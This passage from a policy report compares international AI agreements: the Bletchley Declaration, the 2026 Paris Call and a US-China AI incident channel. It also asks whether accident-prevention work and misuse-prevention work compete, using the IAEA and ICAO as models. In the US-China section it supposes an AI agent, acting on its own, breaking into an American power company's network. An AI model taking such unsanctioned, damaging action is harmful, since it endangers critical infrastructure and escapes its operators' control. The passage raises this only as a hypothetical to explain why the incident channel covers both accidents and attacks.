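Governments have also covered accidents and misuse in the same political agreements, which are easier to reach than a treaty and have so far required correspondingly little.

| Agreement | Members | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Identify shared risks, build national policies, support joint research |
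| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents |
| US and Chinese arrangements, 2026 | Two countries | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, in England. Wasil and colleagues note that its signatories acknowledged risks from both intentional misuse and unintentional misalignment. The declaration set no rules, and its main achievement was that the United States and China endorsed the same description of the problem.

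The Paris Call asks for somewhat more and has far fewer members. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its shared alerts could still be useful, because a company needs to be warned about an attack on its systems whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own.

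#### The United States and China

The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has the best reason to cover both accidents and misuse. Suppose an AI agent running in China broke into an American power company's network. Washington would first want to know whether Beijing had ordered it. A channel reserved for accidents would be of little use until someone had answered that question, which is most urgent while the attack is still going on.

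Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

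So the two leaders could discuss civilian and military AI at the same meeting, which the UN's separate tracks don't allow. Their commitments are much less clear. The incident channel is also too new for anyone outside the two governments to know whether it would work in a crisis.

### Does one task crowd out the other?

Disasters have strongly influenced the priorities of the older organisations. Governments adopted the nuclear accident reporting convention five months after Chernobyl. Hijackings led to ICAO's security standards, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to stronger cockpit doors and a new IAEA fund for nuclear security. In each case governments expanded work on either accidents or deliberate attacks without ending work on the other.

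Safeguards take more than a third of the IAEA's regular budget, while safety and security together get about a tenth. Much of the security work depends on voluntary contributions, which donors can direct or withdraw. Safeguards inspections need a lot of staff, so the gap doesn't prove that safeguards took money from safety. A separate nuclear safety agency might have received even less.

The newer AI institutes changed direction faster than the IAEA and ICAO. Ministers gave the British institute a new focus in a single announcement, and the Commerce Department did the same with the American one. The IAEA and ICAO have duties written into treaties and governing bodies made up of many states, so no single government could drop accident prevention from either. A joint AI body would need similar protection, such as a guaranteed budget for each task and a mandate that names both.
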